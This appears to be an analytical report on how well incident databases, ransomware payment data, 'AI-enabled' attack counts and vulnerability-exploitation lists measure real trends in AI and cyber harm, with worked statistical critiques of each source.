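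Booth reports that the number of entries for AI-generated misinformation and for discrimination fell in 2025, while entries for malicious use, mainly scams and disinformation, had grown eightfold since 2022. These figures come from the AI Incident Tracker, run by researchers at MIT, which uses a language model to sort AIID entries by type and severity. The tracker separates misinformation from disinformation spread by malicious actors, so a fake political video could go in either category, depending on whether the model classifies its maker as malicious. Some of the fall in misinformation entries may therefore be due to the model classifying similar incidents as disinformation instead.

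In MIT's tracker, fraud and targeted manipulation also made up a larger share of incidents every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share caused by AI systems lacking capability or robustness declined. That decline could reflect more reliable AI products or a surge in reported scams. Because the shares must add up to 100%, a surge in scam reports would lower the share of product failures even if products failed as often as ever.

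Severity ratings are still too unreliable to show whether fewer incidents are doing more damage. In a pilot study for MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts rated the severity of 10 incidents across 10 types of harm. Their agreement was 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Several language models scored at least as high when their ratings were compared with those the experts settled on after discussion. The sample was tiny, and the incident reports were often incomplete, a problem better models can't fix.

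### The missing denominator

Even a complete list of incidents would not show how likely harm is, because calculating a rate also requires a denominator, such as the number of systems in use. Santoro (2026) argues in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that nearly every area of AI lacks one, so a doubling of reported harms could mean that AI systems fail more often or only that companies have deployed twice as many.

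It isn't clear what number deepfake incidents should be divided by to get a rate. Santoro suggests several candidates, including the number of synthetic files people create, the number of people who see them, and the number of situations in which one could do harm. Nobody keeps a register of any of these. For recruitment, the number of hiring decisions that AI shapes is also unknown, although an estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants.

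The choice of denominator matters even where data exist. In medicine, one could divide harms by the number of outputs an AI model produces, clinical decisions in which a doctor responds to its advice, or patient visits in which it is running. If a hospital changes its software to generate twice as many background risk scores per patient, harm per output halves, although no patient is safer.

Santoro considers self-driving cars the one area of AI that largely avoids the problem, because regulators can count both crashes and miles. This makes them a good case for testing a news-based database.

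### Self-driving cars in two records

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, ran the test. Their aim was to borrow a method from epidemiology. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments could not measure infections precisely, so they acted on judgements about which phase an outbreak had reached. Abraham and colleagues propose six phases for AI incidents:

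| Phase | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | No recorded incidents, possibly because nobody detected them |
| Rare occurrence | Scattered incidents, at a very low rate |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents growing faster than use of the technology |
| Endemic, unmitigated | A persistently high rate, with no effective controls |
| Endemic, mitigated | Continuing incidents, but fewer and less severe for the amount of use |
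| Rare, mitigated | Infrequent, mild incidents, with controls that work |

An incident type can move back to an earlier phase, for example if a control stops working. Each phase has a suggested response, ranging from watching for early signs to audits and mandatory reporting.

The AIID supplied 75 incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, drawn from 565 news reports. Abraham and colleagues compared these with collision reports filed with the California Department of Motor Vehicles. Companies testing autonomous vehicles on the state's public roads must report collisions within ten days and disclose their mileage every year, or face penalties. Abraham and colleagues give the overlap between the two records as 85 months, from January 2019 to February 2025. Those dates span only 74 months, so either the count or one of the dates must be wrong.

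The two records had little in common. The correlation between their monthly totals was 0.123, which means that one accounted for about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Shifting the AIID series by two months, to allow for slow reporting, raised the correlation to 0.199, still not statistically significant. The AIID had no incident at all in 54% of the months, while the state recorded at least one collision in every month. (The paper also gives the state's monthly range as 0 to 22, which contradicts this.)

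The researchers then assigned each month a phase, using simple rules about how high the count was and whether it was rising. The two records gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would give 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, expresses this as the share of the possible improvement over chance that was achieved:

kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 would be perfect agreement, so this is barely better than guessing. Part of the failure was inevitable because the 46 months with no AIID incident could never match the state's record, which had no empty months. In the other 39 months, the phases matched 13 times, against about 8 expected by chance. That is still poor, but it suggests that the months without incidents lowered agreement more than the mismatches in the other months did.

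The two datasets also differ in scope. The 75 incidents include some outside California, some involving Tesla's driver-assistance software, which a human must supervise, and one in which the navigation app Waze allegedly directed drivers towards a wildfire. None of these would appear in the state's collision reports. Small numbers also limit how high the correlation could be. The AIID recorded between zero and four incidents a month, while the state's data contain 793 collision reports in total. If the state's monthly totals had a standard deviation of about 5, which is a guess based on their range, then even a random sample of collisions as small as the AIID's would have a correlation of only about 0.4 with the full record. The actual correlation is well below that, so small numbers probably aren't the only reason it is low.

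The two records diverged most clearly after October 2023, when the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations because one of its cars had struck and dragged a pedestrian. In the state's record, Cruise's collisions fell from between six and eight a month to nearly zero. In the AIID, which is based on news reports, average monthly incidents rose over the next six months as press coverage spiked, although the rise was not statistically significant. The AIID counts therefore did not reflect the removal of a large source of collisions.

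The state's figures show a real fall in harm, but they would be just as misleading as a measure of how safe Cruise's cars were. The collisions stopped because the cars were no longer on the road, so the count doesn't show what would have happened if the company had sent the same cars back out.

Abraham and colleagues used California's mileage data to calculate an incident rate for autonomous driving. From December 2020 to November 2024, companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles and the AIID recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The raw count was roughly flat over these four years, while the rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month. Abraham and colleagues suggest that the number of incidents reflects growth in driving rather than worsening safety.

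This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The decline has a *p*-value of 0.274, meaning that if the rate had no underlying trend, chance would produce a slope at least this steep about 27% of the time. The calculation also divides incidents from several places by miles driven in California alone. As companies expanded into other states, incidents there would have raised the rate without adding miles to the denominator. The flat count also covers only those four years. Over the full period from 2014, another of the researchers' models shows a significant rise of about 44% every 37 months.

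The phase labels also need to be read with caution. The AIID averaged only 0.6 incidents a month, so a single incident made a month worse than average, and the two "rare" phases never appeared. Whether a month counted as "mitigated" or "unmitigated" often depended on an arbitrary cut-off. Raising it to half a standard deviation above the average moved 26 months from "unmitigated" to "mitigated".

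Abraham and colleagues accept that their statistical method fails on the AIID alone, and they propose that experts read the underlying reports and decide the phase themselves. To illustrate, they removed the Tesla incidents and picked out three turning points in California: Waymo's first recorded incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival in June 2022, and its departure in October 2023. Experts could probably do this with some success. But the researchers already knew the history and had seen the state's data, so their exercise does not show that a panel without that knowledge would have found the same turning points at the time. They also acknowledge that these events mark changes in how many cars were on the road, not necessarily in how dangerous each car was.

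### Deepfakes without a mileage log

The second case study in the paper, which is closer to AI misuse, covers 296 deepfake incidents in the AIID between March 2017 and September 2025. No agency counts deepfakes the way California counts miles, so the researchers instead used the popularity of eight open-source deepfake programs on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. GitHub users can give a project a star, which works like a bookmark. The researchers added up the stars and halved each star's weight every two years, on the theory that older tools fall out of use.

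They then built a model of how many incidents to expect each month:

log(expected incidents) = *a* + *b*₁ × time + *b*₂ × time² + *b*₃ × media attention + log(GitHub index)

Media attention is measured by the volume of Google searches for "deepfake". The "adjusted risk" for a month is the logarithm of the ratio of actual to predicted incidents, so it is positive when there are more incidents than the model predicts.

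This measure jumped in March 2022 and stayed above its earlier average for the remaining 43 months, but raw counts did not surge until 2023. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the underlying risk changed a year before the raw counts showed it. If that were right, adjusting for exposure would have given an early warning.

The timing is doubtful, however. They attribute the break to the release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion, but both seem to have come out in 2023. The break also moves when the settings change. With a faster discount on old stars it falls in February 2022, and in one run with the original discount it falls in September 2021. A version that divides the period more finely shows a gradual rise from late 2021, and adjusted risk moves clearly above average only in January 2023, at the same time as the raw counts. The broad pattern of low numbers before 2022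 and high numbers later holds across these changes. It also appears in the raw data, where incidents rose from about 0.3 a month before the break to 6.5 a month after it.

From February to September 2025, the last period analysed, the AIID recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, more than in any earlier period, yet adjusted risk fell back almost to its long-run average. Under the rules in one version of the analysis, these months count as "rare, mitigated". Abraham and colleagues leave open whether risk really returned to normal or whether the GitHub index simply grew faster than the incidents. Another possible explanation is that the model includes a time trend that curves upwards. It therefore predicts more incidents every year, and a month can look average merely because incidents have risen as predicted.

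GitHub stars are a poor substitute for exposure because they measure interest among programmers, and many people who make deepfakes never visit GitHub. Booth cites an estimate that Grok, a commercial chatbot made by xAI, was generating 6,700 sexualised images an hour in early 2026. That activity would not necessarily add a star to any project.

More seriously, the index measures the wrong part of risk. The popularity of deepfake software is a better measure of what attackers can do, which is part of the hazard, than of how many people they can reach. Dividing harm by that popularity removes some of the danger that the analysis is supposed to detect. If ten times as many people had deepfake tools and ten times as many victims were harmed, harm per unit of tool availability would not change.

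The study's findings about policy are based on even less data. It attributes a large, statistically significant drop in adjusted risk to TikTok's August 2020 rule change, comparing the three months before with the three months after. The AIID recorded 0.2 to 0.3 deepfake incidents a month in that period, so each window would typically contain one incident or none, and a single news story could have reversed the result.

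### What a falling database count could mean

In a news-based database, the reporting rate is the share of harms that journalists cover multiplied by the share of covered cases that reach the database. Suppose harms rise by 50% while the share that journalists cover falls from 10% to 6%. If editors add the same share of covered cases as before, recorded incidents fall by 10% (1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9). Coverage could easily fall like this as a type of harm becomes familiar, because a newspaper that reports on the first family to lose money to a cloned voice probably won't report on the thousandth.

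The same factors can exaggerate a rise. Atherton told Booth that growing media scrutiny of AI accounts for part of the increase in the AIID, and the searches of Balkan news sources show how quickly a determined editor can add to it. The increase is probably partly real, since deepfake tools have become much better and easier to use. But the database cannot show how much of the growth from 233 to 362 incidents reflects more harm rather than more media scrutiny and searching by editors.

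A fall in the count would be better evidence of declining harm if it persisted after editors had the same amount of time to process each year's incidents, and if it appeared within a fixed set of news outlets that they searched equally thoroughly throughout. The evidence would be stronger still if an independent record, such as victims' complaints to the FBI, also fell. New laws may eventually supply more of these records, but Booth notes that the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 require developers to report only the most serious incidents. Most scams that use AI will not meet that threshold, and in more than a third of AIID incidents since 2023, nobody has identified the developer who would have to report them.

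## Ransomware payments, attack counts and changing tactics

Ransomware attacks leave two records that depend less on editors' attention than the AI incident databases do. In a typical attack, criminals break into an organisation's computers, encrypt its files so nobody can use them, and demand a ransom for the key. Many gangs also copy the files and threaten to publish them on a "leak site", where they name their victims. Analysts can count those names, and they can add up many of the ransoms because victims usually pay in cryptocurrency, which leaves traces on public ledgers called blockchains.

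The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis (2026) estimates in *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* that ransomware payments fell by about 8% to $820 million in 2025, while the number of victims that gangs claimed rose by 50%. The share of victims who paid fell to 28%, potentially the lowest ever. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives the 2024 share as 63.8%.

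### Fewer payers, larger payments

If the payment rate applies to claimed attacks, which Chainalysis does not specify, total payments are the number of claimed attacks times the share of victims who pay times the mean payment. The changes from 2024 to 2025 are then:

payers: 1.5 × 28/63.8 = 0.66

mean payment: 0.92/0.66 = 1.40

About a third fewer victims paid, and the mean payment rose by about 40%. The median payment rose by 368%, from $12,738 to $59,556. A median can rise this much without anyone paying more, so the increase doesn't show that gangs now charge a typical victim nearly five times as much. Suppose nine victims pay in the first year: five pay $10,000, three pay $60,000 and one pays $1 million. The next year, three of the victims who paid $10,000 refuse and nothing else changes. The median rises from $10,000 to $60,000 and the mean rises by 46%, while the gangs' income falls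 by only 2%.

Observers disagree about whether gangs shifted toward larger or smaller victims. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* attributes the higher median payment to gangs concentrating on larger victims. Corsin Camichel, whose firm eCrime.ch supplied the count of claimed attacks, told Chainalysis that there were fewer large intrusions and more attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. Camichel could be right despite the higher median if small businesses are now much more likely to refuse to pay.

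### First estimates and later ones

The 8% fall is probably not real. Like the AIID, Chainalysis keeps adding to its totals for past years. It first put payments for 2024 at $813 million and a year later raised that to $892 million, an increase of 9.7%. The $820 million for 2025 is a first estimate, 0.9% higher than the first estimate for 2024. Another revision of 9.7% would bring it to about $900 million, slightly above the revised 2024 figure. Chainalysis expects the 2025 total to "approach or exceed" $900 million.

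Revisions can be much larger. According to ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023*, Chainalysis raised its total for 2022 by 24%. The same percentage increase would raise the 2025 figure to about $1.02 billion, 14% above the current total for 2024.

The evidence for a fall in payments is stronger for 2024 than for 2025. crypto.news' *Ransomware cashouts down 35% as victims snub demand* reported a 35% fall in 2024. Comparing the first estimate for 2024 with the first estimate for 2023, which was $1.1 billion, gives a fall of 26%. Payments therefore seem to have dropped substantially in 2024 and then stayed roughly level in 2025.

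### Who appears on a leak site

Gangs publish stolen files mainly to punish victims who refuse to pay, so a leak site can grow when more victims refuse, even if attacks do not increase. SANS Institute's *Are Ransomware Victims Paying Less?* raises this possibility. In the extreme case, gangs name every victim who refuses and none who pays. In the 2025 figures, the share refusing doubled from 36.2% to 72%, so leak sites would have listed twice as many names even if the number of victims had stayed the same. They listed only 50% more, so the number of victims would have fallen by a quarter (1.5/1.99 = 0.75). The number of payers would then have fallen by two-thirds instead of one-third, and the mean payment would have nearly tripled.

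This is too extreme to be a good estimate. Chainalysis warns that some claims are false and that a name on a leak site doesn't prove the victim refused to pay. The incident response firm Arete told Chainalysis that several gangs had reposted old victims or copied names from other gangs' sites. Independent evidence also points to more criminal activity. Darkweb IQ, a cybercrime prevention firm, counted more private offers of access to hacked networks in each of the first ten months of 2025 than a year earlier. The number of attacks may well have risen, but we can't tell by how much from the leak sites. Another security company, ThreatDown, found an increase of only 8% in 2025, according to CIO Influence.

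The number of victims listed on leak sites has kept growing. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Check Point counted 2,830 in the third quarter of 2026, the most in any quarter so far. Comparitech's separate count of 2,627 was also a record, according to *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026). These totals include a batch of apparently older cases that a group called DeadLock posted in July, which made up most of the group's victims.

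Victims who pay for silence can be missing from the lists. In 2026 somebody leaked the internal chat logs of the Silent Ransom Group, a gang that steals data without encrypting it. According to Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026), the leak revealed the identities of several victims who had paid to keep their cases private.

### A market that changes every quarter

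Coveware, which helps organisations respond to extortion, publishes quarterly figures from its own cases. Its report on the second quarter of 2026, *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised*, describes a record-low payment rate and a median payment that halved in three months, while the average payment rose by 176%. TechRadar's *The end of ransomware?* gives the figures for a year before the latest quarter.

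| Quarter | Share paying | Share paying for data theft alone | Average payment | Median payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 23% | 19% | $376,941 | $140,000 |
| Q2 2026 | Record low | 15% | $1,880,612 | $150,000 |
| Q3 2026 | Just over 20% | Slightly higher | $1,025,278 | $400,000 |

In the third quarter, the median payment rose by 167% and the average fell by 45%, reversing any conclusion from the second-quarter median that extortion was becoming cheaper. Such swings are unsurprising in a small sample. Coveware does not state how many cases it handled in the second quarter, but all the percentages in its breakdown by industry and company size fit a total of 99 (17.2%, for example, is 17 out of 99). If those were all its cases, a payment rate below the previous record low of 23% means that at most 22 victims paid. With 20 payments, an extra $24 million would lift the average from its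 first-quarter level of about $680,000 to $1.88 million. Two or three large settlements could account for that, and Coveware attributes the rise to a handful of unusually large payments.

Many of these came from law firms that the Silent Ransom Group had targeted. Its members phone employees, pretend to be from the IT department, and persuade them to give up their logins or allow remote access. Some have walked into law offices posing as technicians and copied files from the computers. They don't need to encrypt anything, because a law firm may pay heavily to keep its clients' information private.

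For most gangs, stealing data without encrypting it seems to pay less well than it used to. Coveware estimates in *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) that close to 25% of victims paid in the first big campaign of this kind, which the gang Cl0p ran in 2021. Coveware now expects some groups to go back to simpler tactics with more predictable returns. A low payment rate can therefore push attackers towards more damaging methods, such as shutting down a victim's systems.

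### Different samples, different trends

Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) found hardly any sign of the decisive shift from encryption to data theft that Coveware describes. It covers 2,158 organisations that ransomware had hit in the previous year, a much larger sample than Coveware's. Attackers encrypted data in 56% of cases, up from 50% a year earlier, and only 2% of victims faced extortion without encryption, down from 6%.

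Sophos and Coveware could both be right about their own samples. Sophos, a security company, surveyed organisations with 100 to 5,000 employees that considered themselves victims of ransomware, and an organisation that lost only data might not describe itself that way. Coveware's sample consists of victims who seek help with extortion. In the second quarter of 2026, 18% of them had 11 to 100 employees and 19% had more than 10,000, so more than a third were outside the range Sophos surveyed.

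Payment rates also depend on which victims are counted. Sophos reports that 48% of victims whose data was encrypted paid, the lowest share in three years. Among all the victims it surveyed, about 27% paid (48% of the 56% whose data was encrypted), close to Chainalysis's 28%. By this measure the rate rose slightly, from about 25% the year before, because attackers encrypted data more often.

Ransom demands show a similar split. The median demand in the main Sophos survey fell from $1.3 million to $698,000. Among large enterprises, which Sophos studied separately, it nearly doubled to $2 million (Pogorelec, 2026, *Enterprise ransom demands nearly double with median hitting $2 million*). A falling median in one group is therefore weak evidence that organisations in the other face less risk.

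### From software flaws to stolen logins

The biggest change in the Sophos survey was in how attackers got in. Software flaws had been the leading cause for three years, but their share fell from 32% to 18%. The most common causes were now malicious email (26%) and phishing (24%), in which attackers trick people into giving up logins or access, followed by stolen logins (23%). One explanation is that organisations patched their software, so attackers turned to deceiving employees instead.

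Random sampling error, at about two points either way, is much too small to explain a fall of 14 points. But this is a fall in the share of attacks that came through software flaws, and their number need not have fallen. If the total number of attacks was unchanged, attacks through software flaws fell by 44%. If the total rose by 50%, as the leak sites suggest, they fell by only 16% (1.5 × 18/32 = 0.84), and attacks by other methods rose by 81%.

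The survey may also have changed. Sophos surveyed 3,400 victims in 2025 and 2,158 in 2026, so it did not follow a fixed group of organisations. It kept the mix of company sizes consistent, which rules out one likely source of error, but the victims could still have differed in other ways. The 2026 survey also asked about breaches involving stolen identities. If respondents saw those questions first, they may have been more likely to blame phishing or a stolen password.

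Other evidence partly supports the shift. Sophos's summary of the survey adds that 67% of root causes in 661 cases its own staff handled involved identity, such as stolen logins. This is consistent with the shift but does not establish a change from the previous year. Coveware found that phishing and similar deception became the most common method of attack in the second quarter of 2026, while attacks through software flaws declined.

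However, two large security companies found growth in attacks on software. IBM (2026), announcing its annual threat index, reported a 44% increase in attacks that began by exploiting an application open to the internet. CrowdStrike (2026), summarising its *2026 Global Threat Report*, reported that attackers exploited 42% more flaws before they were publicly known. IBM's category is broader than software flaws, since IBM partly blames missing login checks for the increase, so the companies may classify similar attacks differently. But Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) reports that a gang called Akira used a software flaw to attack a record number of organisations in July and August 2025. The period that Sophos asked about includes those months, which makes such a steep fall more surprising.

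Attackers are probably relying more on deception and stolen logins, but the evidence that patching drove them to it is weak. The active gangs also changed. Akira made up only 8% of Coveware's cases in the second quarter of 2026, behind groups that specialise in deceiving employees by phone. If one set of criminals shrinks while another grows, the mix of methods changes even if no attacker switches. A better test would follow the same organisations over time and record failed attacks as well as successful ones. If patching did push attackers towards deception, phishing attempts should rise soon after organisations patch, and rise most where the gangs that used to exploit software flaws are active.

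Defences against stolen logins also have gaps. Among victims who blamed a stolen login, 97% had multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. But in 59% of the cases Sophos staff handled, it was missing where it was needed. Organisations often used it for their online services but not for remote access or older software.

### Damage beyond the ransom

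Total damage can rise even if ransom payments fall, because the ransom is only part of the cost of an attack. The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover stopped production in several countries and caused an estimated £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion) in economic damage, three times the total ransoms that Chainalysis traced worldwide that year. Chainalysis lists the attack among major ransomware incidents but calls it only a "cyberattack", while The Record calls it ransomware. The casino company MGM Resorts refused to pay a ransom after an earlier attack, so that attack added nothing to the payment total, but it cost the company more than $100 million, according to ASIS International.

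The average cost of recovery in the Sophos survey, excluding any ransom, rose 11% to $1.7 million, still below the $2.73 million in the 2024 report. The median stayed at $375,000, so the increase came from more expensive cases. Payments and recovery costs also leave out intimidation. In a survey by the security company Semperis (2025), attackers threatened to physically harm executives in 40% of attacks. *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees' homes and families* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Semperis's 2026 findings, which include attackers targeting employees' families.

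More refusals are still good news because they reduce the reward for each attack. Many victims can refuse because they are better prepared. Among those whose data was encrypted, 66% restored it from backups, up from 54%. But attacks have also become cheaper to launch. Darkweb IQ told Chainalysis that the average price of access to a hacked network fell from $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, which it attributed to competition, automation, AI-assisted tools and a glut of stolen logins. The fall partly reflects a large supply of low-grade access, since the best access still sells at a premium. Even so, cheaper access means that a gang can make money when fewer victims pay.

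### Counting "AI-enabled" attacks

None of these records separates out attacks in which criminals used AI. Companies that have tried to count such attacks report very different figures, largely because they count different things.

CrowdStrike reported that attacks "by AI-enabled adversaries" rose by 89% in 2025. This label describes the attacker, so if a gang uses AI to write one phishing email, all its attacks that year could count, including those that didn't involve AI. But CrowdStrike's press release shortened the finding to "AI-enabled attacks surge 89%", and Palmer (2026), in *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike*, wrote that the number of AI-enabled attacks had nearly doubled.

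Attacks by "AI-enabled" gangs can also rise simply because analysts apply the label to more gangs. Suppose 50 gangs each carry out ten attacks a year, and analysts classify 10 of them as AI-enabled in the first year and 19 in the second. Attacks by AI-enabled gangs rise by 90%, from 100 to 190, although every gang attacks as often as before. CrowdStrike says that most groups that adopted AI increased their attacks, which suggests that relabelling does not explain the whole rise. But it does not explain in its summary how it classifies a group as AI-enabled or whether it compared the same groups in both years. Even if it compared the same groups, those that were already growing fastest may also have been the quickest to try new tools.

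The claim that AI is involved in 84% of ransomware attacks comes from a survey of victims for Semperis' *2026 Ransomware Risk Report*, which CBS News covered in October 2026 in *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*. The figure is the share of surveyed victims who reported that attackers had used AI, which victims can seldom observe directly.

Other surveys set different thresholds. In Proofpoint's *2026 AI-Era Ransomware Report* (2026), 65% of victims said AI had made the attack more effective. An IBM report cited by TechCentral.ie found AI in only 16% of breaches, a category that includes many events other than ransomware. These figures could all be accurate, but they can't be combined to show a trend.

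The MIT Sloan School of Management withdrew an earlier working paper, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), after widespread criticism, as TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports. The paper, produced with the company Safe Security, attributed 80.83% of ransomware events in 2024 to attackers who used AI. This figure also depended on labelling attackers as AI users. According to *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the paper described almost every major ransomware group as using AI without giving evidence.

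Better definitions would fix only part of the problem, because the label "AI-enabled" becomes less informative as AI spreads. If the total number of attacks stays constant and the share that use AI rises from 5% to 84%, the count of AI-enabled attacks grows almost 17-fold. It can then grow by only another 19% before every attack uses AI. The count therefore exaggerates the growth in danger while attackers are adopting AI, then flattens once most of them have it, even if better AI is making each attack more damaging.

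The label "AI-enabled" also covers attackers who pose very different threats. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes a low-skilled attacker who used commercial AI services to break into devices with weak passwords, and another who built a laboratory in which several AI agents tested ways for malicious software to evade detection. Technical skill may not reliably separate such attackers either. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), an Anthropic study of real attacks, challenges the assumption that an attacker's sophistication or range of techniques is a good guide to the risk.

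Measuring what attackers can now do faster, more cheaply or more successfully would be more useful. Ryan Kalember of Proofpoint says in Greenberg's *AI Enhanced Two Thirds of Ransomware Attacks* that AI "hasn't fundamentally changed ransomware" but has improved the attacks that lead to it. The GAO report and the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) both conclude that there is no widely accepted way to evaluate such capabilities yet. Some simple measures do exist, however. CrowdStrike tracks how long criminals take to move from the first computer they enter to a second one, and the average fell from about 48 minutes in 2024 to 29 minutes in 2025. Defenders can't tell from this figure how much of the speed comes from AI, but they can see how little time they have to respond, and the measure will remain useful even if every attacker uses AI.

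## Software flaws, patching and the rate of exploitation

Response time matters especially for software flaws because a fix protects only the computers that have it installed. Someone well-meaning who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker, which writes a fix, called a patch. The flaw then enters a public catalogue as a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), with its own identifier. Computer owners install the patch over the following days, months or years, and some never do. Attackers can exploit the flaw at any stage, even before the maker knows about it. Once there is evidence that they have, the flaw becomes a known exploited vulnerability, or KEV.

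Each of the usual statistics covers one of these steps:

| Step | Statistic that covers it | What the statistic misses |
|---|---|---|
| Someone finds the flaw | Finders' own tallies | Flaws that attackers find and keep secret |
| The maker writes a patch | Makers' bulletins and public code | Fixes that companies make without announcing them |
| The flaw enters the catalogue | CVE totals | Flaws still awaiting a patch |
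| Owners install the patch | Scans for unpatched computers | Computers that a scan can't reach |
| Attackers exploit the flaw | KEV lists | Undetected attacks and the number of victims |

None of these statistics measures damage. A KEV list includes each flaw once, whether attackers used it against a single website or hundreds of companies.

### A falling share of a rising number

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, compiles a list of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV) from the reports of dozens of organisations. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, its researcher Garrity counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of newly published flaws rose by 45%. The ratio of exploited to published flaws therefore fell by about a quarter (1.10/1.45 = 0.76), to 1.4%. It had peaked at 2.7% in the second half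 of 2023.

The ratio fell even though attackers exploited more flaws, because the number of published flaws grew faster. If publication had stayed level, the same 495 exploited flaws would have raised the ratio from about 1.8% to 2%. The ratio is useful for deciding which patches to install first, since it shows that attackers leave most flaws alone. But it is a poor measure of danger, because it depends on how many flaws people find and publish. A company that scanned obscure programs with AI and published 10,000 trivial flaws would lower the ratio without making anyone safer.

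The count of exploited flaws also depends on how hard people look for them. According to Garrity's review of 2025, *State of Exploitation 2026*, VulnCheck gained two sources that year: the security company CrowdSec and VulnCheck's own "canaries", vulnerable computers that it puts online to see who attacks them. In the first half of 2026, CrowdSec was the first to report 64 of the exploited flaws and VulnCheck the first to report 37. The total of 101 is more than twice the increase of about 45 flaws over the previous half-year. Other organisations would have caught some of the 101, but better detection could still explain the whole 10% rise.

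Two other counts make it more likely that the increase is real. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a shorter list of exploited flaws. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counts 324 additions to it in 2026 up to 27 November, 45% more than the 224 it gives for 2025. (The 224 probably covers the same part of the year, because Garrity gives 245 for the whole of 2025.) *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025. That is a 67% rise in the monthly rate.

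The lists show increases of different sizes partly because they include different flaws. A third of the newly exploited flaws on VulnCheck's list are in content management systems, which people use to run websites, and many of those flaws are in add-ons for WordPress. The lists also cover different months. If exploitation accelerated over the summer, a count that stops in June would not show it.

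Publication of software flaws accelerated in 2026. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the year's total passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. *100.000 CVEs* (KIberblick, 2026) gives another count, which stood at 97,664 a day later. Both counts exceeded the 96,000 that experts had projected in September for the full year.

KIberblick also cites VulnCheck as saying that the exploited share has stayed at about 1.4%. A stable share of a fast-growing total would mean more exploited flaws, since 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400. Subtracting the 495 from the first half of the year leaves about 900 in four and a half months, more than double the earlier monthly rate. But the 1.4% may be the first-half figure repeated, so the newer data would need checking before this could count as evidence of a surge.

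### Why the newest flaws look safest

Recently published flaws nearly always appear safer than older ones, because attackers may take months to exploit a flaw and researchers may take even longer to notice the exploitation. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), the full version of Garrity's mid-year report, groups newly exploited flaws by how long they had been public. In 2025, 38% were exploited before publication or within 31 days of it, and 36% had been public for more than a year.

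Suppose that flaws published in 2026 follow the same pattern. Interpolation between VulnCheck's figures suggests that, of the flaws attackers will ever exploit, about 46% would be known to be exploited by three months after publication, and about 66% by 15 months. At the end of June 2026, the average flaw from the first half of that year was three months old, and the average flaw from the first half of 2025 was 15 months old. The share of flaws known to be exploited would therefore be about 30% lower in the newer group, even if attackers eventually exploited the same share of both.

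A fairer comparison gives each group of flaws the same amount of time. Garrity reports that attackers exploited roughly 200 of the flaws published in the first half of 2026 within 31 days, about the same as the 194 reported for 2025 and 196 for 2024. These must be half-year figures, since VulnCheck's breakdown gives 336 for the whole of 2025. That breakdown, which groups flaws by when evidence of exploitation appeared, averages 168 per half-year in 2025 and gives 191 for the first half of 2026. Early exploitation was therefore roughly flat by the first set of figures and up about 14% by the second. Either way, it grew much more slowly than the number of flaws published, so the chance that attackers will exploit a given new flaw within a month has probably fallen.

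Even the 31-day figure can grow, because evidence of an early attack may emerge much later. Garrity thinks it is too soon to tell whether exploitation will eventually catch up with publication. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, also warns that its totals may change as researchers discover past incidents.

### Attacks soon after publication

The median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Meanwhile, the share of flaws exploited on or before publication day also fell, from 28.9% to 23.4%. One of these figures suggests that attackers became faster and the other that they became slower. VulnCheck's breakdown helps to reconcile them:

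| Time from publication to known exploitation | Average half-year in 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before publication day | 128 | 116 |
| 1–31 days | 40 | 75 |
| 32–365 days | 114 | 156 |
| 1–2 years | 46 | 56 |
| 2–4 years | 58.5 | 37 |
| More than 4 years | 55.5 | 55 |
| All | 442 | 495 |

The number of flaws exploited in the month after publication nearly doubled. Slightly fewer were exploited on or before the day of publication, which brought their share back to about its 2024 level of 23.6%.

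Record-keeping may explain part of that fall. VulnCheck also assigns CVEs, sometimes to flaws that attackers are already using, and these flaws count as exploited by the day they are published. It published 81 of the exploited flaws on its list for 2025 and 34 of those on its list for the first half of 2026. If all of these were already under attack when published, leaving them out would shrink the fall by about a quarter.

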